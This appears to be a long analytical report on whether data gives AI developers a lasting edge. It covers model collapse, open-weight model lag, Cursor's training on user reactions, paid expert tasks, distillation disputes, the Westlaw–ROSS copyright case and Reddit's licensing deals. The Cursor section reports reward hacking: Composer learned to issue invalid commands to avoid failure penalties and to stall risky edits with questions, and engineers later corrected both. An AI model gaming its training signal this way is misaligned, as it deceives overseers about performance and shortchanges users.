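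*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse does not occur when each generation's synthetic data is added to the original real data instead of replacing it. Keeping the old data limits how far errors build up. In simple statistical models, if each generation learns only from the one before, the error after ten generations is ten times the original. If each generation learns from all the data so far, new errors matter less as the pool grows, and the total error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the original, which is the sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) shows that the same limit applies to a wide range of statistical models. According to *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), keeping even 1% real data is enough to change the outcome qualitatively.

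*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) comes to the more pessimistic conclusion that mixing in real data does not generally prevent the harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the conflict is about what counts as collapse. The paper counts any lasting loss of accuracy, and its experiments hold the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. That is the right comparison for a developer that could get more real text, but one that has used all its real text must choose between adding synthetic text and adding nothing.

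Kang and colleagues found mixed evidence on model collapse in experiments that covered only one generation of training on synthetic data. Models trained on rewritten text showed no sign of deterioration, but those trained on mixtures with generated textbooks showed the pattern that the theory predicts.

Common Crawl's free archives go back well before ChatGPT, so newcomers can still get copies of the web from before AI-written text filled it. This weakens the competition concern that only established developers have such copies. A newcomer would mainly lack copies of recent writing without AI-written text mixed in.

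### How far rivals trail the leaders

If private text gave its owners a lasting advantage, the companies with the most of it should lead, and those without it should fall steadily further behind. Open-weight models are a good test of this, because most of the best ones come from Chinese developers that don't have Google's or Meta's data.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight models and the leading models with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 had since raised the record to 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Most major open-weight models released since 2024 were two to six months behind at release.

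Other measures give a longer delay. Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months, up from three months in an earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Some developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, so the private ones are probably the better guide. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills.

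On any of these measures, rivals reach each new level within a year, and usually much sooner, but they have not overtaken the leaders, and a lead of a few months can be worth a lot of money. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, describes them as stuck in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Some of the rivals' speed may also come from copying the leaders' outputs, in which case they would slow down if the leaders stopped the copying. The short delay is therefore strong evidence that pre-training text is not a lasting barrier to rivals, but weaker evidence that they could lead on their own.

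The other test cases are Google, which has its search index, YouTube and Gmail, and Meta, which has the posts of several billion people. On Epoch AI's index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, scored 156.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 157.7 two weeks later, and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 in April. The margins of error are several points wide, so the order is uncertain, but neither Google nor Meta was far ahead. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon a score of 53, behind Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

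This shows that owning private data has not been enough for Google and Meta, though it does not prove that the data is worthless. Privacy law and fear of their users' reaction limit how much of it they can train on, and neither company publishes the share it uses.

### Compute, skill or data

A report by Epoch AI, commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that computing power limits progress more than data does. Developers can keep scaling up their models for a few more years on public text and other material, and they increasingly use computing power to produce data, for example by having a model attempt a problem many times and keeping the attempts that work. The computing power used in training has grown four to five times a year since 2010. Google has an interest in the view that its data is not decisive, but little interest in drawing attention to its data centres.

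Computing power explains fairly well why so few companies compete at the top, but it is worse at explaining how they rank. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out almost six months later. GPT-5 scored 150.0 and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. xAI used perhaps 86 times as much for Grok 4 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, and Grok 4 scored 147.4. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor to remove the pattern.

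Better methods account for part of this. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls by a factor of about two and a half each year, which would explain a factor of roughly one and a half over six months. Copying from stronger models, better-chosen text and good post-training could each explain some of the rest.

Skill is the hardest of the three to measure, and people often use the word for whatever the other two don't explain. But much of the work described above takes fairly specific skills: removing duplicates, choosing which text to repeat, and finding the right share of rewritten pages. Two companies can start from the same public web and end up with very different training sets. The more skilled company then has a data advantage that does not come from owning data. Engineers can take the knowledge to a new employer, and researchers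 publish a good deal of it, so this advantage seems less likely to last than one based on an exclusive archive.

### Private video and smaller languages

Video is the most plausible exception. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web's video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens, more than twice their estimate for text. People can watch almost everything on YouTube, which Google owns, but other developers cannot count on permission to copy it in bulk. Villalobos and colleagues judge that there is not enough video and image data to prevent a shortage for language models, and early work on mixing text with other material has found some benefit but not a dramatic one. YouTube could matter far more for models that generate video or control robots, because they have to learn how things move. Rivals have fewer substitutes for video when training those models, but nobody has published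 measurements of how quickly the benefit of more video falls.

Extra text lowers loss more in smaller languages, where developers have less of it. Suppose one developer has 10 billion tokens of good text in a language and another has 100 billion. Under the scaling law, the difference in loss is 0.28 with the original constants, or 0.26 with the re-fit. This is about four or five times the reduction from increasing the training data from one trillion tokens to ten trillion. Both of the smaller dataset sizes are within the range of the original experiments. A newspaper archive or a popular local forum could therefore give its owner a real advantage in that language.

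The formula overstates the advantage, because a model trained on trillions of tokens in other languages can apply some of what it learned to a new one. Developers can also translate or generate text, as OpenAI did for languages where its data was scarce. But translating a text into Icelandic adds little information about Icelandic law or slang, so a private archive of local text is harder to replace than its size suggests.

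## Feedback, expert data and distillation: advantages gained and lost after pre-training

Developers can download most of the text they need for pre-training, but post-training depends on material that people rarely put online. For example, the web has plenty of finished computer code but hardly any record of the suggestions programmers rejected while writing it. Developers therefore record how users react to a model's work, pay experts to write tasks, and build environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can act and a program can grade the result.

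Graded tasks matter because reinforcement learning depends on them. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the approaches that scored well more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter, trace the boom in this kind of training to OpenAI's o1, which learned from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. They warn that a developer with too few good tasks risks wasting much of the extra computing power it buys.

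Coding assistants use all of this material, and the maker of one such assistant, Cursor, has published figures on what it gained from its users' reactions.

### How Cursor trains on its users' reactions

Cursor is a program for writing software. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so the company had a large record of which suggestions people accepted and rejected. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trained Tab on those responses.

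In their simplified version, the model earns a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and nothing when it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Training pushes the model towards higher rewards, so it learns not to make suggestions that the user would probably reject.

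This method needs user reactions to the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. A rival that received Cursor's old logs could not use them this way, because it would need its own users to try each new version. It could still use the logs for ordinary training, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples.

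The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new model would make 79 and users would accept about 32% of them, or about 25, leaving about 54 unwanted suggestions instead of 75. Programmers therefore got roughly the same number of useful suggestions and fewer unwanted ones. That makes the product less annoying, but it isn't evidence that the model became better at writing code.

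By March 2026 Cursor was applying the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours, each trained on billions of tokens from users' sessions. In a test comparing versions on live users, Composer's code was 2.28% more likely to stay in the project, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but they could add up over many rounds.

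Users' reactions can also teach a model the wrong thing. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue one when it was likely to fail a task, because doing so avoided the penalty. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. The engineers noticed and corrected both problems. A competitor with the same records but less skill at interpreting them might have ended up with a worse model.

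### Whether the data gave Cursor a lasting lead

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5 further, first on code and then on simulated programming tasks. On CursorBench, a private test based on the work of Cursor's engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and the resulting model, Composer 2, scored 61.3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9.

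Composer 2 improved much less on a public test, SWE-bench Multilingual. It scored 73.7, while Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 when Cursor ran the test and 73.0 according to Moonshot. Some of the 25-point gain on CursorBench probably came from training in Cursor's software on the kind of work that CursorBench measures. That part of the gain is still valuable to Cursor's customers, but it may not carry over to other uses.

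The report does not isolate the effect of user data. Most of the training it describes took place in simulated sessions, which a company without users could also build. But Cursor chose the tasks to reflect what its users most often ask for, so user data may have helped indirectly by helping Cursor decide what to simulate.

Later models were trained on more of Cursor's data. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, trained Grok 4.5 jointly with Cursor in 2026, and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor that August. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how people and models work with code. Cursor left out the model's CursorBench score because part of Cursor's own code had accidentally entered the training data.

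Grok 4.6 followed about a month later. It scored 70.8% on a newer version of CursorBench, against 70.5% for Claude Fable 5, 70.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 67.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Musk promoted these figures, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals* (2026) repeated them. The 0.3-point lead is very small, and it came on the company's own test. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave it 61 on a broader index, five points more than Grok 4.5 but behind Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was just behind.

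Cursor's models have stood out more on price. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in Cursor's software, while Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest setting cost $4.14 in Anthropic's. Customers pay for tokens, and Grok 4.5 needed 1.9 million per task, against 7.2 million for Claude Fable 5, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop*. A company that knows what its customers ask for can train a cheaper model for that work. But prices also depend on profit margins and computing costs, and Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.6 and Kimi K3 both cost $0.84 per task.

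Cursor's data has not produced a clear lead, but it could still be valuable, because Anthropic and OpenAI also have popular coding tools and learn from their own users. The data may be what allowed Cursor, which started from another company's model, to compete with them at all. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model on different amounts of user data and compare the results, as Klein and colleagues did for web search. Cursor has published comparisons of old and new versions but no such test, so outsiders cannot tell how quickly the benefit of additional data shrinks.

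### Learning from everyone and learning from one user

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright (2023) model competition between firms whose products improve as customers use them, to explain when this kind of data protects a company. Across-user learning pools customers' data to improve the product for all of them, while within-user learning uses one customer's data to improve the product for that customer.

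Learning from all users gives a company an advantage in competing for every customer, whereas learning one user's habits only helps it keep that user. Suppose programmers would pay $5 a month more for an established coding assistant than for a new one because the established one has learned from a million other people. The newcomer must then charge $5 less to win any customer. If programmers would instead pay the extra $5 because the assistant has learned their own habits, the newcomer must still offer the discount to the established assistant's users, but it can compete on equal terms for people who have never used either product.

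Across-user learning can therefore give a company an advantage in the whole market, but only while more data still improves the product. Once the newcomer has enough users to reach the flat part of the learning curve, the $5 shrinks towards zero. The advantage from within-user learning is more durable. It does not shrink as the newcomer grows, because a rival with ten million customers still has no data on this customer. But it only helps the company keep customers it already has, and its size depends on how long a rival's product takes to learn the same habits, which could be a week or a year.

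A product can combine both, as music services do. Canadian Underwriter (2020), an insurance magazine, summarises Hagiu and Wright's comparison of Pandora with Spotify and Apple Music. Pandora tailored its stations to each listener but learned little from one listener that helped another. Spotify and Apple Music relied more on what listeners could learn from each other.

Hagiu calls executives' belief that customer data will make them unbeatable "usually wrong" in an article that Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge* quotes. In an article for the economics consultancy Oxera (2021), he and Wright give the example of speech recognition, where better AI and public datasets reduced the need for a company's own recordings so much that the advantage from customer data largely disappeared. Ordinary network effects tend to last longer, because each new person on a telephone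 network is someone else to call, however many have already joined, while the ten-millionth recording of the same word adds almost nothing to a speech system's accuracy.

Cursor's training on acceptances is mostly across-user learning, because it improves a model that all its customers share. Jackson and colleagues say the company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If those work well, a customer that switched suppliers would lose a model adapted to how it programs, but it would keep its code, from which a new supplier could learn a good deal.

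The distinction also affects which legal remedy would work. Making Cursor share pooled records with competitors could weaken an across-user advantage, but this kind of sharing would also give a company less reason to cut prices to win more customers to learn from. For within-user learning, it would be simpler to let customers take their own records to a new supplier, which reveals nothing about anyone else.

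### The market for expert tasks

Developers can also buy post-training data. In the early years they mostly needed large numbers of people to write and compare simple answers. In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a podcast from the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Mercor, which recruits experts for AI training, says demand began to move in 2024 towards software engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers who could write difficult tasks and ways to grade them.

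A task consists of an instruction and a grader, and it runs inside an environment. The environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and the instruction might be to make a table of revenue by region from raw data. The grader would compare the model's table with a correct one. One spreadsheet environment can support hundreds of tasks.

Barber and Denain collected the following prices, mostly from interviews:

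| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000; rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supplier's contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the ordinary price |

Several kinds of company sell this material. Scale AI was once among the largest suppliers, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024 and all the main laboratories as customers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says that Meta has since mostly absorbed it. Surge and Mercor, which started by supplying human-labelled data, now sell environments too, and many start-ups make only environments. Software companies are natural partners because they know their own products best. Developers are also building more environments themselves, partly to avoid paying suppliers' profit margins and partly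 to keep their training plans secret.

Finding experts is easier than checking their work. A task is useless if the model can get a high score by cheating, such as by looking up the solution. Suppliers have to test and revise each grader many times, and some contractors secretly use a language model to write tasks that human experts are supposed to write. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more.

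### Whether a rival with money can buy the same data

A well-funded rival can buy most expert data. Mercor says it has worked with all the leading laboratories and is their main supplier. Data sold to all of them cannot give one an advantage over the others, though each laboratory may commission different work.

Exclusive contracts are a limited obstacle to competitors. If 1,000 tasks cost $1 million on ordinary terms, exclusive rights would cost $4 million to $5 million. That is roughly what the supplier could earn by selling the same tasks to four or five laboratories, so the premium looks like compensation for lost sales. The buyer keeps those 1,000 tasks from its rivals, but unless the contract also restricts the experts, a competitor can hire them, or others with the same training, to write similar ones. A laboratory would need exclusive control over a large part of a profession to make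 its data irreplaceable, which might be possible only in a field with very few specialists.

The total bill is a larger obstacle for small companies. In September 2025 The Information, a technology publication, reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, which few newcomers could match. But Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on computing power for research and development in 2026 at around $19 billion, so a company that can afford to compete at the top can also afford the tasks. A smaller company could specialise by starting from an open-weight model, as Cursor did, and training it for one line of work. Five thousand tasks would be enough for that and, at $1,000 each, would cost $5 million.

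Tasks also lose their value to the developer that owns them. A model learns by comparing successful attempts with failed ones, so it learns nothing from a task it always or never solves. Interviewees wanted a starting success rate of at least 2% or 3%, and one suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The leader therefore has to keep producing harder tasks. A large collection of last year's tasks is worth little to it, though they could still help train a weaker rival's model.

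Models now help build training environments. For Grok 4.5, engineers specified a problem and how to check a solution, and groups of AI agents then built and tested the environment. Cursor says some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. This lets companies with strong models replace some expert labour with computing power.

Developers cannot always buy the data they need. Cursor has no reason to sell its users' reactions to a competitor, and a software company might agree to work with only one developer. Some companies refuse access. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its shopping site and sued the search company Perplexity over its agent. A rival developer can build an imitation of the site but cannot observe how customers behave on the real one.

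### What distillation copies

A competitor can also learn from the finished model instead of collecting the data. In distillation, a developer gives tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to produce similar answers. The teacher's answers already contain a good approach, so the student does not have to discover one through thousands of failed attempts. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against the competitor's terms.

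In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models were competitive with ChatGPT, but on tests of knowledge and ability the training closed little or none of the gap, except on tasks that the copied answers covered heavily. The models had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but gained little knowledge. The study concluded that developers of open models should concentrate on better pre-training.

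Two studies from early 2025 had much better results, mainly because the teacher models wrote out their reasoning before answering. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with the help of its reasoning model R1. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6%, and another, with 7 billion, solved 55.5%.

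DeepSeek also applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model, without a teacher, and that model reached only 47.0%. For a company with a small model, distillation from a good teacher was cheaper than reinforcement learning and gave a better result.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) needed far less data. They began with 59,000 questions and kept 1,000 that were hard, varied and well formed, each with a solution from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking model. They then trained an open model with 32 billion parameters for 26 minutes on 16 chips. Its score on the same contest rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when they extended its reasoning before it answered. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 36.7%. The contest has only 30 problems, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 points and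 small differences mean little. But the results suggest that a few well-chosen examples can produce most of the gain from a much larger set.

These findings fit with the 2023 study. The student model in *s1* had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, and the examples taught it to use that knowledge by working step by step and checking its work. The 2023 student models lacked much of the knowledge they needed, and even 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers could not supply it. Distillation seems to transfer methods more easily than knowledge, which makes it a greater threat to advantages from post-training than to those from pre-training. But contest problems are short and have one correct answer, and neither of the 2025 studies tested whether a student model can learn to do a day's work in the same way.

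### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaching its terms by using over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. Its post, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accepted that distillation is generally a legitimate method. The same month, according to the legal website Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected outputs from OpenAI's models.

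The accusations grew over the year. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had conducted nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). On 8 September, US government agencies named six Chinese companies in an advisory. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

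The companies said little at first. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when the trade publication TechInformed covered the February accusation, and Alibaba had not answered the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, by 25 June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. He called distillation a widely used technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

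China's Ministry of Commerce answered the US advisory the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral practice that American companies also use, and accused Washington of double standards. That accusation has some force, since American developers have trained on vast amounts of other people's writing without asking. But it concerns whether distillation is wrong, not whether these companies did what Anthropic and OpenAI describe.

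The reported volumes, if accurate, would be large enough to matter. Sixteen million exchanges is about 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its small models in 2025, and 16,000 times the number in *s1*. However, the number of exchanges does not show how many were useful, how many a company trained on, or how much its models improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that neither the American agencies nor Anthropic measured distillation's contribution to Chinese AI as a whole. Anthropic and OpenAI can see their own records, but they have a commercial interest in attributing rivals' success to copying.

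ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, offers a rough comparison. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If this is accurate, a company well placed to judge thought that distillation saved time, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

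### How fast the advantage leaks

Copying can begin as soon as a model is available to the public. *s1* appeared about six weeks after Google released the model that supplied its solutions, and training the s1 model took less than half an hour. Competitors can also rediscover a method without copying outputs. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek matched the finished version on contest mathematics in January 2025, mainly through its own reinforcement learning.

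Open-weight developers match the leaders' earlier results in general ability after about two to ten months, according to measures published by Raschka, Epoch AI and others. That delay is an upper limit on how long post-training data can protect a leader's position in general ability. It reflects all the leaders' advantages, including computing power and staff, so the part due to data alone is probably shorter. The leaders can stay ahead by collecting new feedback and harder tasks, but they have to keep paying for them.

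Suppliers should lose advantages that depend on private use more slowly. Competitors can query a public model, but not one that Cursor or another supplier has adapted to a single bank's software and offers only to that bank's staff. They would have to win the bank as a customer and learn its habits from scratch. An established supplier could therefore keep that customer for years without having a better model to offer anyone else.

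## Westlaw, Reddit and the price of licensed content

Competitors can read Reddit posts and news articles, but they can't see how a bank's staff use a private coding assistant. The owners of public text can still keep developers from training on it. Copyright lets them object to copying, a website's terms of use can forbid automated collection, and login pages and limits on crawlers make bulk copying difficult. The longest court fight over these restrictions concerns Westlaw, a legal research service.

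### How ROSS obtained Westlaw's headnotes

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw. The court rulings on it are public and nobody holds copyright in them, but Thomson Reuters' editors add headnotes, short summaries of each point of law that link to the passages they summarise. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered plain-language legal questions with passages from rulings.

ROSS had about ten million rulings but lacked examples that paired a question with good and bad answers, so it asked to license Westlaw's content. Thomson Reuters refused because ROSS was a competitor, according to the district court's ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc.* (Bibas, 2025).

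ROSS then bought about 25,000 memos from a company called LegalEase. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from rulings, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the memo drafters used thousands of headnotes to write the questions. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS therefore got many of its questions, and the right answers to them, from the work of Westlaw's editors.

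Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in May 2020. The cost of the case led the company to close in January 2021, four years before any court decided whether it had broken the law.

### Why the courts ruled against ROSS

Copyright protects the expression of an idea only if that expression is at least slightly creative. ROSS argued that headnotes were too close to the public rulings to qualify. Bibas left that question to a jury in 2023 but later decided that the headnotes were creative enough. He compared an editor to a sculptor, who creates by choosing what to cut from a block of marble. He then checked 2,830 headnotes against the memos and the rulings, and found that ROSS had plainly copied 2,243, about a tenth of the 21,787 in dispute. He left the rest for trial.

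ROSS's main defence was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors:

- **Purpose of the copying.** ROSS used the headnotes to build a commercial product that did much the same job as Westlaw, which counted against it.
- **Nature of the original.** Headnotes take less creativity than a novel, which helped ROSS.
- **Amount used.** ROSS's customers never saw a headnote, which also helped.
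- **Effect on the market.** ROSS meant to replace Westlaw, and its copying could also harm a potential market in data for training legal AI. This counted heavily against it.

Earlier courts had allowed companies to copy software as a step towards a new product, but in those cases the copying was necessary, for example to make a game run on someone else's console. Bibas found no such need because ROSS could have written its own questions or paid LegalEase to write them without using headnotes. By that reasoning, the headnotes fail the second test for a data moat, since a rival could replace them. If a company in ROSS's position can replace the data, it also has a weaker defence for copying it and little chance of showing that it is an essential facility.

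The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. It accepted that training an AI was a slightly different use of the headnotes but called it "minimally transformative at best", as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court also found a "rapidly developing" market for licensing headnotes as training text, even though Thomson Reuters had not licensed its headnotes to others for that purpose. It had used them to train its own search tool.

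That headline is broader than the decision. The licensing market was one consideration among several, and ROSS was a direct competitor whose system only retrieved existing text. The court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, which writes new text. Lawyers still expect parties in generative AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

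Opinions on the ruling mostly follow the commentators' interests. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writes for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) takes the other side, although the group's members are writers too. It argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect an expression when the idea can be stated in very few ways. This criticism is the more serious one for competition, because if there are only a few accurate ways to summarise a legal rule in one sentence, protecting one of them gives its owner some control over the rule itself.

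### Why ROSS's antitrust claims failed

ROSS also accused Thomson Reuters of illegally maintaining a monopoly. One claim challenged the refusal to license the Westlaw database, which was close to an essential-facilities argument. According to *Westlaw Must Face Antitrust Claims*, the court dismissed that claim early, along with a claim that Thomson Reuters used baseless lawsuits to block competitors.

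ROSS accused Thomson Reuters of tying, which means selling one product only to customers who also buy another. It said the company forced lawyers who wanted its collection of public law to buy its search tools as well. LawNext's *In Westlaw ROSS Litigation, Judge Allows ROSS's Antitrust Case to Move Forward* (2022) reports that the judge then in charge let this claim proceed in April 2022, noting that Thomson Reuters had sold the law as printed books for decades.

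ROSS's tying claim failed once it had to produce evidence. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2024), Judge Bibas required proof that enough customers wanted the two products separately. ROSS had one relevant email from a law firm and its own employees' vague recollections of interested customers. The books did not help show separate demand, because they came with printed search tools such as indexes and tables of contents. ROSS objected that a successful tie leaves no such evidence, since nobody can buy the products separately. Bibas partly allowed for this by accepting that ROSS could instead show that customers would have asked for separate products if they had not been intimidated or kept uninformed, but ROSS did not try.

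ROSS also failed to define the markets in which it claimed Thomson Reuters had too much power. Its economist spent three short paragraphs on one market and six on the other, and did not examine possible competitors in any depth. The defeat is therefore weak evidence that Westlaw lacks market power. Winning might not have helped ROSS much, because the claim concerned access to public law and ROSS already had ten million rulings. The headnotes would have stayed under copyright.

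### The California rulings and the book settlement

Two federal judges in California reached a different result in June 2025, in cases that authors brought over generative AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, mainly because the authors had no evidence of harm to their sales.

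Judges Chhabria and Alsup disagreed about piracy and about what counts as harm. *Training on Trial* (2026) explains that Chhabria did not treat the unlawful source of the books as decisive. He took seriously the theory of market dilution, in which a flood of AI-written books reduces sales of human-written ones even if it copies none of their sentences. Alsup rejected that theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competing authors.

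Both judges refused to count lost licence fees for AI training as harm. They considered the argument circular, because a developer deprives an author of a fee only if the law already requires the developer to pay one. The courts in the ROSS case, however, accepted harm to a training-data market. No ruling binds the whole country. The Third Circuit's covers mainly Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and the California decisions do not bind other judges.

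If more courts follow the Third Circuit on this point, each licence that a large developer signs will help prove that a licensing market exists, making it harder for the next developer to train without paying. Google and OpenAI could therefore raise their competitors' costs by buying licences, whether or not they intend to.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. Anthropic agreed to pay roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered past copying and did not include a licence for future training.

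A newcomer may be able to do this much more cheaply, because Alsup also held that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. If a used copy costs $20, half a million books would cost $10 million, plus scanning. If other courts agree with Alsup, a later rival would pay far less than the company that trained early, at least for books.

### Reddit's contracts and technical blocks

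Reddit is in a weaker position than Thomson Reuters because its users own the copyright in their posts. It relies instead on its terms of use and technical blocks. In 2024 it began blocking crawlers whose owners had no agreement with it. That July, the news site 404 Media reported that Bing and other search engines had stopped showing recent Reddit posts, while Google, which had a licence, still did. Reddit denied that its deal with Google was the reason.

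Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025. It alleged that Anthropic's crawlers had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them, in breach of Reddit's terms. Anthropic disputed the claims.

That October, Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-collection companies in New York, alleging that they had evaded Google's blocks to take Reddit posts from its results pages. Reddit said it had published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the text appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. If that is right, licensing content to one search engine can expose it to everyone who copies that engine's results.

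Canadian news publishers combined the two approaches when they sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026. Mills reports that they accuse it of breaching their terms of service and of evading technical protections, which the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids. Such claims do not depend entirely on fair use, because a developer could have a right to train on an article and still be liable for how it collected the text.

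But contracts may not give websites that much control. In 2024 Alsup dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the data-collection company Bright Data, reasoning that X could not use state law to create its own version of copyright over its users' posts. Reddit's claims against Anthropic are open to a similar objection. Computer-trespass law has limits too, as LinkedIn found when it tried to keep the analytics company hiQ away from public profiles.

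### What licences cost

Most prices come from press reports, because few companies publish them.

| Owner and buyer | Reported price | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google | about $60 million a year | two to three years |
| Reddit and OpenAI | about $70 million a year | not disclosed |
| News Corp and OpenAI | over $250 million in total, partly in credits | five years |
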